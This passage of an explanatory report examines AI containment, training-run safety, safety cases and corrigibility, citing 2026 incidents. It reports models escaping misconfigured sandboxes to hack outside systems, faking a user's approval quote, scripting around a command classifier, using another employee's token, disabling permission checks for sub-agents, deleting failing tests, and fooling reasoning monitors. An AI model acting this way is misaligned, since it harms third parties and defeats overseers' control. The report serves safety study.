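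Anthropic began looking for such incidents on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. By the next day, it had found the first three among 141,006 runs. When it published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The search had overlooked one set of runs, so the Opus 4.6 incident from January was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

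The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random sample of one run in 100 would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six. Checking every route to the internet before the first run would have been much more reliable, because the fault was in the environment and existed whether or not a model used it.

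Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is surely right, so the incidents do not refute the claim about sealed environments. But they show how much depended on an assumption that nobody had tested. In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it also blamed the models' readiness to explain away signs that the targets were real.

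Other companies had similar problems. On August 4 OpenAI (2026) reported that test configurations at two outside partners had let its models exceed their intended boundaries. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after a testing company misconfigured the environment, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). After so many cases in one summer, developers should not rely on a boundary until someone has shown that it holds.

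### What Anthropic changed

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added more layers. The new rules for internal tests and outside partners address what had gone wrong:

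- *Checking the seal.* By default the environment may connect only to the model itself, and the evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- *Giving instructions instead of assurances.* Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet. The old prompts told it that there was no internet, and this false statement gave Claude a reason to treat whatever it reached as part of the exercise.
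- *Setting tasks that the model can finish.* Agents that can't complete an exercise often look for a way around it, as the early Opus 4.6 did.
- *Watching while the model works.* In Anthropic's own evaluations, a classifier now blocks attempts to escape, or to use an unexpected internet connection, before the command runs. It then ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. When it reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but without compromising anything outside the sandbox. Misconfiguring a sandbox is evidently an ordinary mistake that even a company with a large security team makes repeatedly.

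Anthropic replayed the three July incidents to its monitors. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. A different set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true. This is good evidence for hiding the agent's explanations from whatever decides whether to allow its actions. Anthropic ran all these tests itself, on incidents it already knew about. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company also engaged METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

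### The cost of isolation

Good containment can disrupt research, as it did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

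The isolation rules Anthropic described in August 2026 require stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. They also cover software that a model's output could compromise just by passing through it. New network controls are meant to ensure that compromising one component is not enough to open a route to the internet or to another internal network. These controls guard against relying on a single layer, as Anthropic admitted it had done.

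OpenAI says that these changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for their new environments. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

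Isolation also delays safety research, because safety researchers need to run powerful models with tools. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which shortened the delay but did not remove it.

Some of the expense comes only once, when a company builds the new environments. But Anthropic points out that a sandbox also needs upkeep, since each new capability needs its own configuration and anything that requires the network weakens the isolation. Huang and Zhou describe the aim as the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent do its job. They add that a sandbox partly offsets this expense by leaving the user far fewer requests to approve. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can work in a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage it can do.

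Some experiments need the real system, whatever the budget. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its cybersecurity tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need internet access, and for those it intends to work out with the evaluators whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

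A team can also limit what an agent can reach from inside its container and require approval for anything else. Magentic-UI runs its web browser in an isolated container and lets the user list the websites that the agent may visit. The agent has to ask before visiting any other site. It can work freely inside this boundary, and a person reviews only what crosses it. This works well when an agent needs to download two datasets in an afternoon. It does little for a trial of a new chatbot on live customers, because every answer crosses the boundary and would need a person's approval.

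A shared cluster presents a different difficulty because it is hard to copy. Suppose it has 1,000 machines and several hundred users. A full duplicate would cost about as much as the original. A ten-machine copy can show whether a new setting loads properly and whether a test job starts, but not what happens when everybody submits work at once. The wide file searches that Zheng and colleagues warn about would look harmless on such a copy, because no other users would be there to notice the slowdown.

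The administrator could run a better test by recording a week of real jobs and replaying them on the copy, but the recording would show only how people behaved under the old rules. If the agent lowers the age limit for files from 90 days to 60, other people's agents may start refreshing the dates on their files a month sooner. The administrator will discover this only after changing the limit on the real cluster.

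## Training runs and results known only by carrying them out

Anyone who changes a rule on a live cluster has to wait to see how its users respond. Training a new model involves a similar wait but costs much more. A reviewer can read the code, data and settings beforehand, but nobody knows how the model will behave until it exists, and by then the run has already had some of its effects.

### The four parts of a training run

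A reinforcement learning run has four parts: the compute it uses, the actions the model takes while it learns, the changed weights, and the later use of those weights.

Computing time used for a training run can't be recovered. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that usually train AI models, in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run of that size would cost about $4.8 million a day, and nobody else could use those processors in the meantime.

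The actions continue throughout the run. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model in development may not have completed its safety and alignment training. It may therefore behave worse than the version customers eventually get.

The team can store the weights for a month while testers examine them, and postpone all further use until the testers finish.

| Part | When it takes effect | Can it wait until somebody has reviewed the finished model? | What deleting the model achieves |
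|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | As the processors work | No | Nothing, because the processor time is gone |
| Actions during reinforcement learning | With each command or message | No | It prevents further actions but leaves the effects of earlier ones |
| Changed weights | When somebody uses the finished model | Yes | It removes the model |
| Later use | With each use | Yes | It prevents new uses but leaves whatever the model has already produced |

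In reinforcement learning, the weights can be left unused only after the run ends, because during the run each updated version produces the next batch of attempts. In *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model takes no actions, and a team that deletes the result loses only the computing that produced it.

Deleting a bad model after reinforcement learning undoes only part of the run. The model that got past OpenAI's network controls on September 20 had already sent requests to a public chatbot, and deleting its weights would not have recalled them. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those incidents may not all have come from training runs, but an organisation whose systems an agent has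 entered still has to investigate, even if the model is deleted.

### When an AI launches the run

Agents now launch training runs themselves. The agent in the case study, for example, designed and trained models on a shared cluster. In such work, the conduct of both the agent and the model it trains matters, but a reviewer can easily check only one of them.

Suppose a research agent has to train a small model to repair faulty programs. It writes a scoring procedure that rewards the model whenever a program passes its tests. After getting approval for the settings, it launches the run at six in the evening. Overnight the model learns that deleting a failing test earns the same reward as fixing the fault. The agent has followed every instruction and would stop the run if anyone asked, but nobody is awake to ask, so the model practises cheating for twelve hours.

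Approving a launch therefore means permitting many thousands of actions by a model that has not yet learned to take them, whereas an administrator who approves deleting a fixed list of files knows what will happen to each one. Even a perfectly corrigible research agent offers no protection against what the new model does, because the agent's corrigibility does not pass to the model it trains.

The fault can also spread before anyone finds it. If the research agent uses the new model to grade examples for another run, a second model learns from the bad grades, and deleting the first model doesn't undo that. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 call for a way to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that developers can remove the effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Removing them may mean returning the second model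 to a checkpoint from before the bad grades and repeating the training from there.

### Putting review before each part

Developers have begun to move some reviews earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, bases the timing on what a model can do. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to deploy the model, so the protection covers actions during training as well as later use.

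OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the extra requirement exists because a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without a malicious user, even inside the company before release. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on September 1. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* start later in a model's development, because they apply to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

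OpenAI also postponed some runs, which is the only way to put review before the computing. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Larger runs for future versions of Astra waited longer. In its August 18 post, OpenAI said it was using smaller training runs and evaluations to assess how the models behaved, test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before starting the largest run. It restarted that run on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI confirmed the requirements in its September 1 announcement but did not report separately what the smaller runs had found, so outsiders can't judge how much the decision depended on them.

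Reviewing a trained model before internal use protects the company's own staff and systems from it. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before it was used more widely inside the company. Anthropic spent 24 hours assessing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before making it widely available internally. A day is long enough to run many automated tests, but it is a short time for finding rare behaviour. The concealed file edits described earlier occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so a test of 10,000 typical interactions would have had less than a 10% chance of including one.

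GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of finished weights failing a review. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided not to release it. The company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, which would preserve much of the computing already done but would also involve another round of actions by a model in training.

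### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give this definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions to develop a system, which includes training it, as well as to decisions to deploy it.

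The argument consists of a main claim, smaller claims that would together establish it, and evidence for each smaller claim. For a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice an attempt, and staff would stop the run in time. The evidence for the first might be a record of skilled attackers failing to get out of the model's environment. This structure lets a critic see which claim is weakest and how much depends on it.

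On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and leave out internal and external deployment.

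The fullest account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
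4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case while training is under way, the company follows a plan for immediately pausing every affected run.

The individual veto matters a good deal. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent, even chance of spotting a fatal flaw. A majority vote would stop the run half the time, while letting any one of them stop it would do so seven times in eight. But the reviewers read the same document and may share the same blind spots, so the real advantage is probably smaller. The dissent report is a sensible response because it gives them something to read that the training team didn't write.

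A safety case that can lapse during the run also suits training better than a single approval at the start, because the model keeps changing and evidence about Monday's checkpoint may not apply to Friday's. The weakness is that all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI's guidelines give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the case, and make senior leaders' performance reviews depend partly on it.

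### What had happened by the end of November

The September 20 incident happened 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under the August requirements, so those requirements had not been sufficient. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports, and resumed on October 1. During the pause, teams of AI agents attacked the training environment and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

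Training resumed only three days after OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases, when the company was still putting them into practice. On November 18, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before moving to external use. The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

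The Straits Times reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A safety case that relied on those monitors would have been wrong without anyone at the company knowing.

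In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will test claims that resemble parts of a safety case, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

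Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such a delay comes before any of the four parts of a run, including the computing.

### Results that are unsafe to verify

Pauses give people more time and safety cases give them better arguments, but for some research neither is enough. For example, an agent might propose a training method meant to keep AI systems far more capable than people honest. Reviewers can study the written proposal for a year, but the direct way to find out whether the method works is to train such a system, give it real power and see what it does. If the method fails, the test itself may cause a disaster.

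*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a drug trial as an example with the same structure. Giving the drug to a patient is the most direct test, but if the drug kills the patient, the result comes too late to help them. Testing the drug on cells in a petri dish is safe, but the cells may react differently from a person. Between these extremes, researchers usually have to give up some safety to get more direct feedback.

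Griffin argues that this trade-off is less severe in capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at tasks, than in alignment research. A company that wants an economically productive AI can try it on increasingly realistic work. The financial and legal risks rise as the work becomes more realistic, but the company can usually try again after a bad result. Even vague questions eventually lead to measurable results. Research ideas are hard to judge, but a good one should improve benchmark scores. A document on company culture is equally hard to judge, but a well-written one may increase profits.

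Alignment research may have no such middle ground for the systems that matter most. Developers can't release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust its weights. A safer substitute is to train agents to produce alignment research that human judges like, but this may yield research that only looks good. Griffin concludes that automated alignment research could fall behind capabilities research, and fail, even if the alignment problem is solvable in principle.

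According to Griffin's note, automating capabilities research may well produce a dangerous system, but researchers can usually test whether the system has become more capable without causing that danger in the process. Griffin also concedes that the line between capabilities and alignment research is blurry, and leaves open whether there are fairly safe, fairly direct tests for alignment.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a "honeypot" test using the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the incident began. In a simulation, the model could try to solve the task honestly or attack the surrounding security infrastructure. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This test is much more direct than asking judges whether some research looks convincing, and it put nobody outside at risk. It is less direct than it seems if the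 model can tell it is being tested. Making the simulation more realistic reduces that problem, but a perfectly realistic test of how a model behaves with real power would have to give it that power.

More review time does not help with this. The reviewers of the Riemann proof had everything they needed in the files, but a reviewer of the honesty method needs an observation that no one has made yet.

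### Errors in research that is hard to judge

Bowkis and colleagues examine what happens if developers rely on AI agents to produce this sort of research anyway. In their scenario, Agent N and its human colleagues run experiments on Agent N+1 and combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is reassuring, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

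Agent N can make mistakes even with no intent to sabotage, and some would look strange to a human reviewer. An agent might tip off the model being tested by naming a test file `scheming_test.py`, which a person would be unlikely to do. Current models also misreport their work when a task is very hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People catch many such errors today, partly because the tasks have clear answers.

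Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave. If the theory has a 5% chance of being false, and every study fails when it is false, the chance that all ten miss the danger is at least 5%. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to make the same assumptions, and reading the studies one by one would not reveal that an assumption is shared.

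Science has recovered from errors of this kind before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such recoveries depend on being able to try an idea, see it fail and revise it. If an overconfident safety assessment leads developers to deploy a misaligned system, they may discover the error too late to correct it.

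The argument is strongest for systems well beyond human ability, and much weaker for a model whose tricks people can still recognise. It also suggests some experiments. Researchers could give agents the unfinished records of a project whose results came out after the agents' training data ends, then compare the agents' conclusions with the project's results. They could also ask non-experts to judge, with AI help, work that experts can already assess. Both methods measure how agents and reviewers perform on hard research questions without anyone acting on an uncertain answer.

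### Staged trials

If nobody can safely try the final version of something, the natural alternative is to approach it in steps. Medicine does this by testing a drug on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it used smaller runs before the largest one. The case for staged trials depends on four premises:

1. A smaller run can do only limited harm.
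2. A serious problem in the larger run would already appear, at least faintly, in the smaller one.
3. Reviewers would recognise it.
4. The developer would then stop or change the plan.

If all four hold at every step, a developer can move from small runs to very large ones with a chance to prevent each harm before it occurs.

The amount of computing in a run is a poor guide to the harm it can do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which involves no training. After restarting its largest run in August, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. A short run can be dangerous from the first step if it starts from a capable model that has a way out to the internet. A small early stage is safe only if it also uses a weaker model or a tighter sandbox, and preferably both.

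Developers can predict some properties of large training runs well from small ones. A model's error in predicting text tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing to train it. One common formula is L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computing, L is the error, b is negative and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. A few small runs are enough to estimate a, b and c. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. OpenAI also said in the report that some abilities were still hard to predict.

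However, there is also evidence that behaviour can change abruptly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, cites research by Olsson and colleagues on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it without changing its weights. According to the post, this ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing, so a model's risks might change over a threefold increase or less. That inference goes beyond the evidence, because the research concerned a useful skill and not a harmful tendency, but the finding is still a good reason to keep each increase in computing small.

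Increasing the size of training runs in smaller steps takes more computing overall. If each run uses r times as much computing as the one before, all the earlier runs together use about 1/(r − 1) as much as the last. Tenfold steps therefore add 11% to the computing used by the last run, threefold steps add 50%, and doubling each time adds 100%. A change that happens over a fivefold increase could fit entirely between two runs tenfold apart, leaving no sign of it in the smaller run. With threefold steps, at least one run would fall partway through the change. Developers can avoid most of the extra computing by pausing a single large run at successive checkpoints for tests, although by the time of each test the model has already acted up to that checkpoint.

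The most relevant recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra. In early September, OpenAI described its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as its most aligned model. Within a month, OpenAI had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and less careful about staying within its permissions. Good results for one model evidently did not carry over to the next, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether extra computing or something else in the training caused the decline. OpenAI caught it before release because it tested the new model instead of relying on the old results.

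Small training runs are therefore good evidence about a larger model's prediction error but weaker evidence about how it will behave. Behavior is hardest to predict when a new ability undermines the tests themselves. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to influence its own training. Every study that assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable at the same time, even if it had been right about all the smaller models.

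A warning sign is useful only if somebody understands it. Misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch because they write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, so the stages with the most at stake may also be the hardest to monitor. OpenAI's training guidelines call for developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a level at which the run may not continue.

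*Stopping.* In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and withheld a finished model, which gives some support to this premise. Doing so put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it has since used to argue for common rules. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company proposed that all developers agree on capability thresholds and show sufficient safeguards before building a system beyond each one. Under such an agreement, a developer that stopped at a threshold would not lose ground to rivals that carried on.

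The proposal measures progress partly by *perplexity*, a measure of a model's error in predicting text. Small runs predict perplexity better than any other property, so developers could estimate in advance when a planned run would cross a threshold. Perplexity is less useful for judging what models past the threshold would be like. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and perplexity is an even weaker guide to whether either would stay within its permissions.

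## What depends on the AI's own restraint

Whether a model stays within its permissions matters most when nothing else would stop it from exceeding them. Late review, backups, approval gates and sandboxes each leave some acts uncovered. There is an argument that safety in these cases depends on corrigibility:

1. Some research acts take effect before anyone can review the effect.
2. Nobody can undo some of those effects.
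3. Approval gates and containment do not cover all such acts at an acceptable cost.
4. So for the acts that remain, safety depends on how the AI chooses to act.

### How well the argument holds

Some effects happen before review and some are permanent, but many acts that escape review, such as running a pointless job, do little harm.

Whether gates and containment can cover the rest without unacceptable drawbacks depends on who decides which drawbacks are acceptable. A company that keeps its agents away from live databases relies less on their restraint than one that gives them access to finish a migration by a deadline.

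Some gates also work only if the agent is honest. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes a case from the company's internal use of Claude Fable 5.1. An experiment needed processors that a deletion would free, but the deletion required the user's explicit approval. The model passed the check by making up a quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please". An approval button that only the user could press would have prevented this. On another occasion, when the classifier that checks the agent's commands was out of service, a near-final version of the model wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file, so that it could get around future outages. It then saved the method for reuse.

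The conclusion leaves out the option of not doing the work. It also leaves out competence, since an agent that wants to respect its limits will still delete a shared volume if it believes the volume is its own. The argument is sound with those two additions, but a developer has a good deal of control over how many acts it applies to.

### Leaving execution to people

A natural reply is that AIs should only propose the remaining acts, writing and explaining each command for a person to run. This offers more protection than another approval request, because an agent that can't execute anything can't act on a misread instruction, however capable it is. The person uses their own account, sees the results as they appear and can stop partway. People are also slow, which limits how much can go wrong before somebody notices.

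If a team's agents propose 20 hard-to-undo acts a day, and a careful engineer needs 15 minutes to read, run and check each one, the work takes five hours a day. A leading AI company might reasonably accept that to avoid losing a dataset, but 200 such acts a day would need more than six engineers doing nothing else. Someone who pastes in commands all day may also read them no more carefully than Anthropic's testers read permission requests. People also make their own mistakes, as happened at Kyoto University with no AI involved.

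Leaving execution to people doesn't work when the research requires the model itself to act. Reinforcement learning rewards what the model does, and having a person carry out every step would slow training to a human pace. Likewise, a trial of a new chatbot has to let the chatbot answer.

The agent must also be unable to execute actions itself. If it can find a working credential, a rule that it may only propose actions still depends on its restraint. In one of Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Mythos 5 had to create a pull request but found GitHub's command-line tool blocked because of security concerns. It found another employee's access token among the cluster's stored secrets, noted in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway.

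### Checking the agent instead of the act

Another objection is that relying on the agent's restraint only moves the problem, because somebody has to verify that the agent has it. A developer who can't check every deletion must instead check the agent that does the deleting.

This is correct, so corrigibility can't replace verification. But checking an agent has an advantage over checking its acts. A developer can test the agent in a simulated cluster and read the transcript at leisure, and one round of tests provides evidence about many later acts.

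Tests give only indirect evidence of an agent's restraint. A proof that passes its check stays proved, but a new version of a model needs new tests, and good results may not carry over to situations the tests left out. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute showed Mythos 5 pairs of records, one from real use and the other an imitation, and asked which was which. Anthropic's June system card reports that the model was right 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility of a test in the Institute's unprompted evaluation, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

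### What the disposition has to contain

For inseparable activities, the agent's disposition needs at least four parts:

- *Staying within the authorised scope.* An agent with permission to delete files older than 90 days stops there, even if it has freed only 30 of the 50 terabytes.
- *Asking before a step that is hard to undo.* The question describes the exact effect and goes to somebody who can judge it.
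- *Stopping when told, without leaving systems half-changed.* The agent needs to know at every point how it would stop.
- *Reporting effects at once.* A colleague who hears about a deleted file the same day may still have a copy.

*Corrigibility* (2015), the classic account of the subject by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, considers an agent whose goals may give it a reason to resist shutdown. It requires the agent to tolerate or preferably assist correction, and not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. The agent should also repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it creates.

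An agent that accidentally deletes a colleague's dataset breaks none of these requirements, because they concern the programmers' control over the agent. On a shared cluster, the agent also has to avoid harming people who have no control over it. Still, two of the requirements have turned out to be very relevant in practice. Fable 5.1's script for getting around outages is close to the opposite of reporting a broken safety measure. Anthropic also found that the model occasionally wrote scripts to launch other agents with permission checks switched off, which weakens people's control over those agents. This happened in fewer than 0.001% of monitored responses.

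The companies' own rules for their models come closer to the four parts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, and treats the moment just before one as when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Otherwise it encourages Claude to keep long tasks moving, for example by making its choices clear and reversible.

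The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec treats autonomy more like a contract. The model works within an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, the questions it may settle alone, and a time or condition at which it must stop. The model should control its side effects and tell the user about them.

For the disk cleanup, both documents suggest that the agent should ask before changing 90 days to 60. They differ more when the instruction is vague. "Free some space" sets hardly any scope, so a contract gives the agent little guidance. The constitution's appeal to judgment still applies, but a reviewer will find it harder to tell whether the agent followed it.

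### When stopping does more harm than finishing

Suppose an agent is converting a database of a million records to a new format and, halfway through, its supervisor tells it to stop. The old software can read only the old format, and the new software can read only the new one. Stopping now would put the database out of service. Finishing would take another 20 minutes, and so would converting the first half back.

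Stopping immediately causes an outage, which gives the agent a reason to finish, but the supervisor may know something the agent doesn't, for example that the new format is cutting the last digits off every measurement. Finishing would then ruin the other half million records. Letting agents finish whenever that seems better would also undermine every order to stop, since an agent in the middle of a task will usually have some reason to think it worth completing.

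It is better to arrange the work beforehand so that the conflict rarely arises. The agent could convert the records in 1,000 batches of 1,000, each in its own transaction, while temporary software reads both formats. If each batch takes two seconds, the whole job takes about 33 minutes, and the agent can stop within two seconds at any point and leave the database working. This approach requires somebody to write and test the temporary software.

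Some steps can't be safely interrupted. For example, cutting the power to a storage device during a firmware update can leave it unusable. Before starting such an update, the agent should tell whoever approves it that it will take, say, four minutes and can't be safely stopped partway, so that they accept this when they approve it. If an order to stop arrives during the update, the agent should finish the update and do nothing else. In all other cases it should stop, describe the state of the system, and let the supervisor choose between finishing and going back.

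A clean stop also should not depend on the agent still running. OpenAI's Control Room cuts a job off from the model within 35 seconds of an order, which may leave the agent no time to tidy up. The batches still protect the database, because it completes or cancels each batch without the agent.

Anthropic's September audit scores models on reckless tool use, ignoring explicit constraints and bypassing approval, but no listed score measures the condition of a system after a model working on it is interrupted. The nearest evidence concerns whether models abandon a bad course of action. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote the beginnings of sessions in which the model was already undermining safety research, then let the model continue. According to Anthropic's June card, Mythos 5 actively continued undermining the research in 14% of cases, Mythos Preview in 2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1%. When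 Mythos 5 did so and the prepared beginning included reasoning, its own reasoning did not match its output 69% of the time, which suggests concealment. The Institute cautions that a model may never reach such a situation in real use.

### Tests of destructive and out-of-scope action

Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe detailed tests of destructive behaviour. The April test of Mythos Preview puts the model partway through a task in a simulated live system, where another AI model generates the result of each command. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and the model can't consult a person. The model fails if it does something destructive or gives up before looking properly for a safe solution. Giving up counts as a failure because a model that refused every task would otherwise get a perfect score.

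Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the findings, gives total failure rates of 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview's total of 0.8% is a large improvement, at least in a simulation.

In a harsher test, Anthropic collected records of its own coding sessions in which a model had deleted files, killed jobs or forced changes to a repository without explicit permission. It cut each record off just before the destructive act and had models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original sessions. Both acted destructively less than half the time, even though a model had done so at the same point in the original session. A model that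 behaves well once in a given situation may therefore behave badly the next time.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic extended this test to as many as eight actions in a simulation of the original session. Although more capable, Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and more likely than Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic had found such reckless and destructive actions "substantially reduced". Its destructive actions also tended to do wider damage, for example by changing a shared database instead of local code, and they bypassed safeguards more often.

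The published rates are easy to misread because they count different things.

| What Anthropic counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive acts in the simulated live system | Mythos Preview | 0.3% of the time |
| Destructive next action, at a point where a model had already gone wrong | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | Below 50% |
| Internal coding sessions flagged as destructive | Claude models | 1–2% of sessions |
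| Responses that got around a restriction in internal use | Fable 5.1 | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |

A coding session can contain hundreds of completions, so a rate per session will usually look much worse than a rate per completion. The lowest figure also includes only what an automated monitor found.

Serious failures occurred elsewhere despite good test results. In its account of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic identified a recurring problem of recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It considered these cases more serious than the behaviour described in its earlier system cards.

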